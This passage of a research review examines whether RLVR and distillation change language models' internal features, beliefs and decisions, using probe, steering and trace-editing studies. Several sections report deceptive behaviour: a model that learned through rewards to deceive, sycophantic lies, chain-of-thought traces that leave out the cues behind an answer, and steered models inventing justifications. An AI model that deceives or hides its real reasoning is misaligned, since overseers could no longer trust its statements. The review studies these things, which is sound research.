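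Zhang and colleagues also tried power sampling, which makes a model's likely answers even more likely without training it. It helped on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. If RLVR only made the starting model's likely answers more likely, power sampling should have done better.

The two studies disagree about how much the opening matters. Wang and colleagues found that the models before and after training made similar predictions after the first two tokens, while Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain came later. These findings are partly compatible, because two models can agree closely on average and still differ at the 4% of positions that decide the answer. Harder problems don't fully explain the rest of the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues' openings also helped on AIME 2024. The studies also used different models and training problems, and Wang and colleagues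 allowed nearly four times as many tokens, but nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

The two experiments also support different conclusions. A fixed opening adds almost no information about the problem, so when it matches RLVR, the ability must have been in the starting model. The hybrid uses the trained model at every step, so training could have added the ability to choose the right token at the critical 4% of positions. The hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the starting model. Its lead over the starting model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. Using the trained model's choices is therefore compatible with solving more problems than the trained model solves by itself.

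### What a more likely solution means for belief

At the scales researchers have tested, RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. This fits the access view, except on some puzzles that the starting model almost never solved. It doesn't support the elaboration view, because making some solutions more likely also changes what the model asserts.

Suppose that before training, a model gives the right answer to a problem in 12% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 60%. Anyone who asked it several times would conclude that it believed the wrong answer. If training raises the share of right answers to 96%, the dispositional account says the model's belief about that problem has changed, because it now consistently asserts something else. On the representational account, the model may never have had a stored answer to change, just as it may not store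 the product of two large numbers.

The claim that the starting model "could already" solve the problem also relies on a weak sense of ability. A model that finds a proof once in 500 attempts normally can't tell which attempt succeeded, so researchers have to check the attempts against an answer key. Training builds some of the information from these checks into the model, so that it can reach the answer without them.

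This matters even more for opinions. If a raw pretrained model answered a moral question a thousand times, its answers would probably include most of the views people hold. Training that makes one of those views dominant changes what the model tends to endorse, so finding the trained model's opinion among the earlier answers wouldn't show that training hadn't changed its values.

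## What changes inside the network

The case for the elaboration view also depends on the assumption that reasoning training leaves a model's internal features unchanged. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a city, a minus sign or the start of a new step. Researchers test this assumption by comparing the network's internals before and after training.

### How far the activations move

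One way to measure what training changes inside a network is to give the model the same text before and after training and compare its activations. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and the other by distillation on correct traces written by Qwen3-32B. For each type of task, they found the two directions in which the activations varied most and averaged each model's position along them over all texts and layers. The drift is the distance between the averages before and after training.

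| Type of task | Drift, RLVR | Drift, distillation | Starting score | Score after RLVR | Score after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.5 | 19.2 | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| General tasks | 36.9 | 38.2 | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

On mathematics, distillation moved the activations more than twice as far as RLVR but improved the scores slightly less. On the general tasks (conversation, common sense, following instructions and hallucination), the two methods moved the activations almost equally far, but RLVR raised the average score by 7.5 points and distillation lowered it by 24.6. The distance the activations move is therefore a poor guide to what has changed. It is also based on averages along only two directions, so it can miss a change that moves the activations one way for some texts and the opposite way for others.

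The two copies differ more clearly in what they write. Huan and colleagues asked both to write a resignation email and checked where each token ranked in the starting model's predictions. Only 14 of the RLVR copy's tokens had changed rank, compared with 158 of the distilled copy's. Many of those 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which a resignation email doesn't need.

### How small the weight change is

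Researchers can also subtract the starting model's weights from the trained model's. The weights form large matrices, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the change in each matrix into simple components, ordered by size:

Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each component is a column of numbers *u* multiplied by a row of numbers *v* and scaled by a strength *σ*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, describing one component takes about 8,200 numbers, while describing the full change takes 16.8 million.

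In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest component of the change in each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the starting model. The resulting model averaged 99.17% of the trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests. This figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it overstates the share of the gain from training, which the paper puts at over 99%. If training raised accuracy from 40% to 50%, a model with 99.17% of the final accuracy would score 49.6%. It would have 96% of the gain, which is still a large share for so small a part of the change.

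Some of the other large components of the change also improved reasoning when Cai and colleagues added them alone, though less than the largest one did. The largest component develops steadily during training. By extrapolating from the first 40% of one run, Cai and colleagues built a model that averaged 53.31% on six benchmarks, compared with 53.38% after the full run.

Distillation and other fine-tuning changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much, and a single component recovered much less of the improvement. Hu and colleagues report a similar contrast in attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. Many new heads became involved in reasoning during distillation, and far fewer did during reinforcement learning.

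### Old features with new uses

A trained model can use an existing feature for something new. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of thought and tries another. They compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with the version DeepSeek distilled from R1.

The researchers ran the distilled model's traces through both models and recorded the activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each change of course. They subtracted the average activations elsewhere to get a backtracking direction for each model. The two directions were similar (cosine similarity 0.74, where 1 means identical). Adding the raw model's direction to the distilled model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as adding its own direction did. Adding either direction to the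 raw model's activations produced no backtracking.

So training taught the model to backtrack in response to a feature it already had. The direction has little direct effect on the probability of words like "wait", so it doesn't work simply by making them more likely. It is also active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, so it can only be part of the mechanism. Ward and colleagues studied a single distilled model, and RLVR might work differently.

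*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in factual recall. It compared the activations of instruction-tuned and reasoning models as they read a fact as a statement ("Code 57.95 refers to urinary catheter replacement") and as a question ("What is medical code 57.95?"). The activations of the two kinds of model were very similar for statements but diverged for questions. This suggests that the models represent the facts in the same way but handle requests for them differently. The models differ in more than their reasoning training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

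A second experiment in the paper does isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B-Instruct on obscure facts that it had probably never seen, then tested it on common facts of other kinds that it had failed to recall in three attempts. It now recalled 10.1% of them, compared with 0.96% for a copy fine-tuned on the same obscure facts. Some of the successes could be luck, but luck probably explains little of the difference. As the access view predicts, the model had become better at recalling facts that the reinforcement learning data didn't contain.

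### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its starting model

Comparing features one by one can miss a change in how a model combines them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to rebuild reasoning models from their starting models and measured how much of the improvement they recovered. They call this three-step method constructive model diffing.

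1. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into types. To do this they averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of patterns and describes any set of activations as a sum of a few of them. With only 5 to 15 patterns in the dictionary, each one came to represent a broad type of reasoning step, such as checking a result.
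2. They learned a steering vector for each type in the starting model. They ran the reasoning model's traces through the starting model and found the places where the two predicted different next tokens. At those places, they adjusted the vectors until adding the right one made the starting model more likely to write what the reasoning model had written. A small extra network learned how strongly to apply them.
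3. They let the reasoning model decide when to use each vector. The starting model writes the answer while the reasoning model reads along. Where the two predict the same next token, the starting model continues unaided. Where they differ, the reasoning model's activations determine the type of step, and the program adds the matching vector to the starting model's activations.

The gap recovered is

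(rebuilt model's accuracy − starting model's accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − starting model's accuracy)

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the four pairs trained by RLVR, the rebuilt models recovered about 76% of the gap on average, with steering on roughly 5–12% of tokens. For the four distilled pairs, they report 11%, though their results average about 8.5% across all three mathematics tests. The ninth pair included QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training.

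The fairest comparison is among three reasoning models built from the same model, Qwen2.5-32B. All three score between 97% and 98% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered, GSM8K | Gap recovered, MATH500 | Tokens steered, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RLVR | 93.6% | 59.8% | 11.5% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 23.3% |
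| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on traces, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 28.6% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. This fits Ward and colleagues' result on backtracking.

The conclusion about RLVR is weaker for the larger models. On MATH500, the rebuilt models recovered 95% and 83% of the gap for the two smallest RLVR pairs, but only 50% and 60% for the two largest. The rest of the gap could come from something new the models learned through RLVR, or the vectors could be too crude to capture an existing skill. The same doubt applies to the distilled models, according to the paper.

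### What the rebuilt model borrows

The rebuilt model also gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, which reads every token and chooses when and how to intervene. The steering vectors come from the reasoning model's predictions too. These interventions could carry enough information to supply the answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors, applied so rarely, can't do so. If the program steers 40 tokens and chooses among 15 types each time, its choices can carry up to 40 × log₂ 15 ≈ 156 bits, and a whole number below 1,000 needs only about 10.

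Nothing suggests that the vectors spell out answers in this way, but their timing can still convey information. If a vector that prompts checking is added only after a mistake, the starting model benefits from the reasoning model's ability to notice mistakes. In control experiments, picking the type of step at random cut the share of the gap recovered from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random places cut it to 28% for the 32-billion-parameter model and made the 1.5-billion-parameter model perform worse than it did with no steering.

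A large part of what training adds can therefore be the ability to choose when to take a step. However, Venhoff and colleagues tested accuracy only in mathematics, and many of the step types they found were specific to calculation, so their result doesn't show whether a model's opinions or values would be recovered in the same way.

### Formatting first, reasoning later

Researchers can follow training step by step if they use a fixed dictionary of features. Features are hard to match across versions of a model when each version has its own autoencoder. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all its later versions. They then measured how much each feature's average activation changed. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained on mathematics for 600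 steps.

Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. Those that grew weaker responded to the objects and units in the problems and to connecting text. The change was over four times larger near the end of the network than in its early layers.

The training reward required the answer to be correct and inside a special wrapper, so Du, Tang and colleagues counted correct answers with and without the wrapper. They also added the strengthened features to the starting model, without training it, to see whether this would have the same effect.

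| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Wrapper used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with added features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Short training mostly taught the model to put its answers where the grading program would find them, and steering had the same effect. The differences in the middle column are within sampling error. Training for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate raised the share of answers that were correct in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests a modest improvement in reasoning. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, so part of that increase could be due to chance.

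The researchers tested a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before training and right afterwards. They drew 64 answers to each problem from the model as it was before training. It solved every problem at least once, and its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%.

They also found a small set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing these lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features had almost no effect. But forcing the same arithmetic features to activate in the starting model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. These features stay active throughout the trained model's answers but fade during the starting model's. Timing may explain the contrast with Venhoff and colleagues' high recovery rates, because they used the reasoning model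 to determine when to intervene and this experiment did not.

A simpler intervention, showing the untrained model a few worked examples, worked better on easy problems. It raised the model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% it reached through training. On the harder MATH-500, the examples produced only about a third of the improvement that training did.

The dictionary left about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the researchers measured the changes mainly at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They could therefore have missed a new feature in the unexplained variation, or one that appears only in the middle of a long trace.

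### Probes for truth before and after training

A more direct test of changed beliefs would be to train a probe for truth, an opinion or a value on the starting model, then apply it to the same model after reasoning training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for truth in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, but with ordinary instruction tuning. They trained probes on the raw Llama 3.1 8B to separate true statements from false ones, such as statements about which country a city is in. On the instruction-tuned version, the accuracy of these probes was within 4 percentage points of that of probes trained on the tuned model itself, for all six sets of statements. Steering the tuned model with the raw model's truth direction also switched its answers between true and false about as well as steering with the tuned model's own direction.

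Other kinds of truth were less stable. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether probes trained on other kinds of truth and falsehood could detect sycophantic lies, where a model tells users what they want to hear. It scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 0.74 in two base Llama models but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions, so post-training had separated this kind of lying from the rest.

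In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) come closer to testing reasoning training itself. They took 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B saved during RLVR, planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's working, and trained probes to detect them. For the main type of mistake, the probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840 across all versions, a variation within the margin of error. The same method could tell early versions from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but hardly at all during the reasoning steps.

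This is evidence that the model's representation of arithmetic errors stayed the same, but the test was not demanding. The model's accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. When trained on more examples, the probes scored 0.983 at the best layer, which left almost no room for RLVR to improve the representation. The first version they tested had also already been through 200 steps of RLVR. In Du, Tang and colleagues' main experiment, about 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, so much of the change in OLMo could have happened before the comparison began. Representations of arithmetic errors are also very different from political opinions or moral views.

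A changed probe score can also mislead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.1 8B that learned through rewards to deceive. A truth probe scored 0.000 on it, which means that the probe still separated true from false perfectly, but with the labels reversed. A probe with no information would score about 0.5. Models that followed an instruction to deceive showed the same reversal if they deceived every time. Anyone comparing probe scores before and after reasoning training would therefore have to check whether the model had lost the information or had only begun to answer differently.

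### Small edits with large effects

Even if reasoning training barely changes a network, the model's beliefs and conduct could change a great deal. Du, Li and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B refused none of a set of harmless requests, but refused all of them when the researchers added a single direction to its activations. Removing that direction lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 1%. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that small changes to the activations of distilled DeepSeek-R1 models during reasoning could reverse their final answers.

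Small changes have large effects partly because a model must choose one answer. Suppose its preference for "yes" over "no" on some question is a score *s*, and the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ). At *s* = −0.1 the probability is 47.5%, and at *s* = +0.1 it is 52.5%. A model that always gives its more likely answer would switch from "no" to "yes", even though little inside it had changed. If the same small shift affected thousands of finely balanced moral questions, the model would appear to have adopted new moral views.

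Whether beliefs have changed therefore depends on whether an internal change affects the parts of the network that determine what the model asserts and does, not on how large the change is. For RLVR in small and medium-sized models, the premise that features stay the same is roughly right, at least in mathematics. It is more doubtful for distillation. But the elaboration view also requires that the model keep using its features in the same way, and the experiments on backtracking, recall and the timing of reasoning steps all suggest that it doesn't.

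## Whether the answer is settled before the thinking

The elaboration view also needs the claim that a model settles on its answer before it starts thinking. The usual argument for this claim has two premises:

1. Researchers can read a model's final answer from its activations before the thinking starts, or soon afterwards.
2. If they can read an answer that early, the model has already decided on it.

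Therefore, the thinking is rationalization, which justifies the answer without affecting it.

The answer can't be settled before the thinking on every question, since in about 19% of cases thinking changed whether Qwen3-8B got a trivia question right. It could still be settled beforehand on most questions, or on particular kinds.

### How early the answer can be read

*Reasoning Theater* compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished reasoning trace. Attention probes predicted the answer from the model's activations. In forced answering, the researchers cut the trace off and had the model answer immediately. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the unfinished text and either named the answer reached so far or reported that there wasn't one yet. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly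 tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions.

On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the model reading the text couldn't identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. To measure the difference, the researchers calculated how fast each method's accuracy was rising at every twentieth of the trace, then averaged the gap between the probe and the text reader. A score near zero means the answer became readable from the text and the activations at the same rate. A high score means the answer was already in the activations and only slowly became readable from the text.

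| Model | Gap on MMLU-Redux | Gap on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The scores probably overstate how much the text conceals. The probe always predicts an answer, but the text reader could abstain. If a model leans slightly towards B at the start and ends up choosing B, the probe gets credit for a correct prediction, and the reader gets none for noticing that the trace hasn't reached a conclusion.

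Models can settle on an answer early even without reasoning training. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are not reasoning models, from just before they began to reason step by step. On questions about anachronisms and social situations, the probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly, with AUROC scores of at least 0.988. Scores were lower, between 0.69 and 0.88, on logical deduction, which was also the task where the models did worst without reasoning and gained most from it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found a similar limit on tasks that combine several steps, where the exact answer became readable only in the last one or two steps.

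*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) used forced answering on a finer scale. Datta, Zhao and colleagues stopped the trace before its first sentence and again after every sentence, and had the model fill in an answer each time. Because these answers often switched back and forth, the researchers also calculated smoothed results, which counted a new answer only after it had lasted for several sentences. On average across four tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. The smoothed results vary widely between tasks.

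| Task for Qwen3-4B | Answer changed during thinking | Average tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool from a list | 1.2% | 856 |
| Multiple choice | 33.0% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 107 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 76.5% | 1,193 |

The 32% average therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The multiple-choice figure also includes some chance matches, because a model guessing at random among four options would match its eventual answer a quarter of the time. When the researchers removed the thinking completely, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple choice and 60 on mathematics. The paper's title fits the results for tool choice but not those for mathematics.

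The first premise is therefore true of easy questions and mostly false of hard ones. This is what we would expect if thinking were useful, since a model doesn't need to think about a question it can answer at once. Which questions are easy also depends on the model. *Reasoning Theater* found that the answers of the smallest distilled R1 model (1.5 billion parameters) could barely be read at the start of the same MMLU-Redux questions that the full-size R1 seemed to answer immediately.

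### Whether a readable answer is a decision

An answer can be predictable without being settled in advance. A waiter may know what a regular customer will order before she opens the menu, but she would still order something else if she saw on the menu that the dish was sold out. Similarly, if a model reaches answer B in 90% of its traces, a probe that always predicts B will be right 90% of the time, even though the thinking leads to a different answer in the other 10%.

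A further problem is that a probe may seem to detect the model's decision when it is only detecting the next answer the model will mention. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and asked it to write out its reasoning. They trained two probes on the activations just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, in cases where it hadn't yet named the right one. The probe trained to predict the candidate the model was about to mention was right 96.6% of the time. The probe trained to predict the model's final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing.

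The result did not hold for ordinary multiple-choice questions. When Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with thinking on, the probe for its final answer beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the option the trace would mention next beat its baseline by 23. The first probe could read the final answer even before the trace had mentioned any option. When the model was wrong, this probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking the answer the model would give rather than the correct one. Han and colleagues can't tell why the two results differ, because the experiments used different tasks, models, probes and positions in the text.

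If the thinking were only a show, expressions of doubt such as "wait" should be as common in the trace when the activations indicate a firm answer as when they don't. In *Reasoning Theater*, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end in 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux responses. In these, 2.0% of the steps were a reconsideration, a sudden realization or a change of course, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. Backtracking therefore tends to accompany real shifts in confidence, but a ratio of about two to one is weaker than the almost exclusive link described in the paper's summary. The doubt sometimes appeared in the text before the probe's confidence moved and sometimes after.

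The tokens a model writes after its last change of answer aren't necessarily wasted. The last change can be identified only in hindsight, and a later check that found no mistake might have changed the answer if there had been one to find. To show that an answer is fixed, researchers have to alter something and see whether the answer stays the same.

### Steering a decision before the first word

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reasoning model's decision to use a tool can be predicted before it starts thinking. Two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, received a request and a list of available tools and had to decide whether to call one. A linear probe on the activations just before the first thinking token predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Its predictions agreed with those of a probe at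 the end of the thinking more than 80% of the time.

To test whether this early signal has any effect, the researchers steered the models toward or away from calling a tool, along the direction that separates decisions to call one from decisions not to. According to the paper's summary, this reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The rates below are for the strongest steering, each from 100 examples. GLM-Z1-9B had no non-thinking mode.

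| Model and benchmark | Call prevented, thinking on | Call prevented, thinking off | Call induced, thinking on | Call induced, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | – | 21% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | – | 79% | – |

Steering with an unrelated direction reversed no decisions at all, so the effect is specific to this one.

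The traces often justified the reversed decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same problem but concluded that setting the volume to 100 was correct. Two other models classified how the traces had changed, and they agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, the trace contained invented facts, default values or user intentions. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

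This is the best evidence for the second premise, but it has a serious gap. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the direction from activations before the thinking, but they kept applying it while the model wrote its trace. The steering may therefore have changed the decision by altering the thinking token by token, even if the model had decided nothing beforehand. Comparing the results with thinking on and off suggests that something like this happened. If thinking only justified an earlier decision, steering should reverse about as many decisions with thinking off as with it on. In Qwen3-4B at full steering strength, it reversed more with thinking on in every comparison, and more than twice as many on When2Call. A cleaner test would steer only the last token before the thinking.

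The invented justifications show that a model can rationalize a choice researchers imposed on it, but not how often it rationalizes its own choices.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction for the answer from a model's activations. In a 32-billion-parameter R1 model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on one benchmark. The direction therefore affects the answer, but the result is weak evidence about when the answer is settled, because removing the direction could also interfere when the model writes the answer at the end.

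### Altering the trace

Another approach is to change the text of the trace. If the answer is already fixed, the changes shouldn't matter.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) first used forced answering to find where a model becomes confident. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic and science. Confidence often jumped at a single sentence. On MATH-500, the largest jump in a gpt-oss-20b trace was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. The jump often came 13–23% of the way through the trace in the Gemma model and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. Many traces went through one or more confident wrong guesses before the jump.

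The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, but in only 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model could see an intact copy of the early part of the trace only in the first case. Even so, the answer depended on what the model had written before the jump.

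Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which thinking had turned a wrong answer into a right one or otherwise greatly changed the model's confidence, so they can't say how often thinking matters. They found that when it does, the model typically settles on its answer partway through and then keeps writing. The later part of the trace is therefore typically redundant, even on hard problems.

Models likewise rely more on a single reasoning step when the problem is harder. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The corrupted steps contained altered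 numbers in GSM8K but misleading statements in the other two. To compare the same kind of error, Jia and Mu also altered numbers in the reasoning for harder arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of those errors led to a wrong answer.

Gemma 2 is not a reasoning model. In one that is, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fewer errors carried through to the answer, which Jia and Mu attribute to the model's tendency to check its work. This makes such tests harder to interpret for reasoning models. The answer may survive a corrupted step because it was already fixed, or because the model detected the mistake, in which case the thinking still contributes to the answer.

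Thinking may contribute to the answer even when a sentence in it is wrong or ignored. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied activations from single tokens of a reasoning trace into a run where the same model had to answer arithmetic problems directly. This often produced the correct answer, even when the original trace had ended in a wrong one. As with the filler text that improved recall, the activations can help the model in ways that the words don't show.

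Only one of these experiments compares a model across stages of training. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on addition after each of three successive stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. Each version gave a final answer after reading a trace written by itself or by one of the others. Traces written by the RLVR version led to the highest accuracy whichever version read them, and the three versions did about equally well when they read the same trace. Probes for whether a digit had to be carried worked about as well after supervised fine-tuning as after RLVR.

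In this case RLVR improved the model's traces, and its answers depended on them. The versions given the better traces may have copied sums already in them, but even then the traces determined the answers. The finding covers only short additions and one small model.

### The Martingale Score

On open questions, such as political opinions or forecasts, a model's position can move by degrees. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured whether thinking merely strengthens the position a model starts with. They relied on a rule from probability theory, the martingale property. If a rational reasoner's current confidence in a claim is *p*, their expected future confidence must also be *p*:

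E[Δ*b* | *b*_prior = *p*] = 0

Δ*b* is the later confidence minus the earlier confidence, *b*_prior. New considerations can raise or lower the reasoner's confidence, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from *b*_prior alone, because a reasoner who expects to become more confident should already be more confident.

The Martingale Score *M* is the slope of the line that best predicts the change in confidence from the starting confidence:

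*M* = Σ(Δ*b*ᵢ − mean Δ*b*)(*b*ᵢ − mean *b*) / Σ(*b*ᵢ − mean *b*)²

where *b*ᵢ is the starting confidence on question *i*. Suppose a model starts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three questions and ends at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The changes are −0.1, 0 and +0.1, and the starting points differ from their mean of 0.5 by −0.3, 0 and +0.3. The score is (0.03 + 0 + 0.03) / (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) = 0.06 / 0.18 ≈ 0.33. It is positive because the model became surer of whatever it already favoured, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If its views had moved towards the middle, the score would have been negative.

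The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, in three domains: forecasting events, taking positions on disputes from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and deciding whether a conference should accept a paper based on its reviews. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and rated the confidence it expressed from 0 to 1. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the Reddit disputes. Instructions to think critically had little overall effect.

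These scores are for a single step of reasoning, so their effects can compound. If each of ten steps had a slope of 0.05, the model would end up 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times as far from its neutral point as it began.

A model that starts out too cautious can also get a positive score. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to claims that are true 90% of the time and 0.3 to claims that are true 10% of the time. If thinking moves these figures to 0.9 and 0.1, the model becomes perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, which looks like extreme entrenchment. For forecasts, He and colleagues found that setups with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions, which is some evidence against this explanation. They found no such relationship for paper reviews, and the Reddit disputes have no correct answers to check against.

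Measurement error works in the opposite direction. If GPT-4o happens to rate the starting confidence too high, the next rating will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have moved back towards the middle. With independent errors, the expected score is

(*β* × *V* − *N*) / (*V* + *N*)

where *β* is the true slope, *V* the variance of the model's actual starting confidence and *N* the variance of the errors. For a model with a true slope of 0.1, a *V* of 0.04 and an *N* of 0.01, this gives (0.004 − 0.01) / 0.05 = −0.12, so real entrenchment would look like open-mindedness. The errors may well be substantial, since other judges' ratings, including those of two people, had correlations of between 0.72 and 0.88 with GPT-4o's. This makes the positive scores more impressive but means that a score near zero doesn't show that a model reasons without bias.

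The two problems push the score in different directions, so its size is hard to interpret and models are hard to compare. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 in eight of the nine combinations of domain and prompt. This might suggest that reasoning training reduces entrenchment, but R1's traces may contain more steps, so a smaller slope per step could still add up to a larger effect. He et al. state that they did not systematically study reasoning trained with reinforcement learning.

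Even if the scores are accurate, they don't support the claim that answers are settled in advance. On the elaboration view, a model's confidence should either stay the same or move only in the direction it already leaned. A slope of 0.1 means the starting position predicts a small part of the movement on average, so individual traces can still reverse a model's position.

### Causes that the trace leaves out

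A trace can affect an answer and still be an inaccurate account of the reasons for it. Researchers usually call this accuracy faithfulness, and they test it by giving a model a cue and checking whether the trace mentions the cue when the answer follows it. In 2025 experiments that *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 5,100 examples containing hints about a user's preferences. All 15 adopted a preference without mentioning it more often when the hint came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and usually more often when the hint was implicit. More thinking reduced these omissions in OpenAI's gpt-oss models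 but not consistently in others. The omissions make traces unreliable as explanations, but they don't show that the answer came first, because a cue can influence which considerations a model writes down, and those considerations can then determine the answer.

### Where the early answer came from

Even if a model's answer is settled before it starts thinking, as seems to happen when Qwen3-4B picks a tool, reasoning training may still have produced that answer.

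If training repeatedly rewards reasoning traces that end in a particular choice, the model may come to favour that choice before it writes anything, much as a chess player who has analysed a position many times sees the right move at once. A refusal that a probe can detect before the thinking starts may have developed in the same way.

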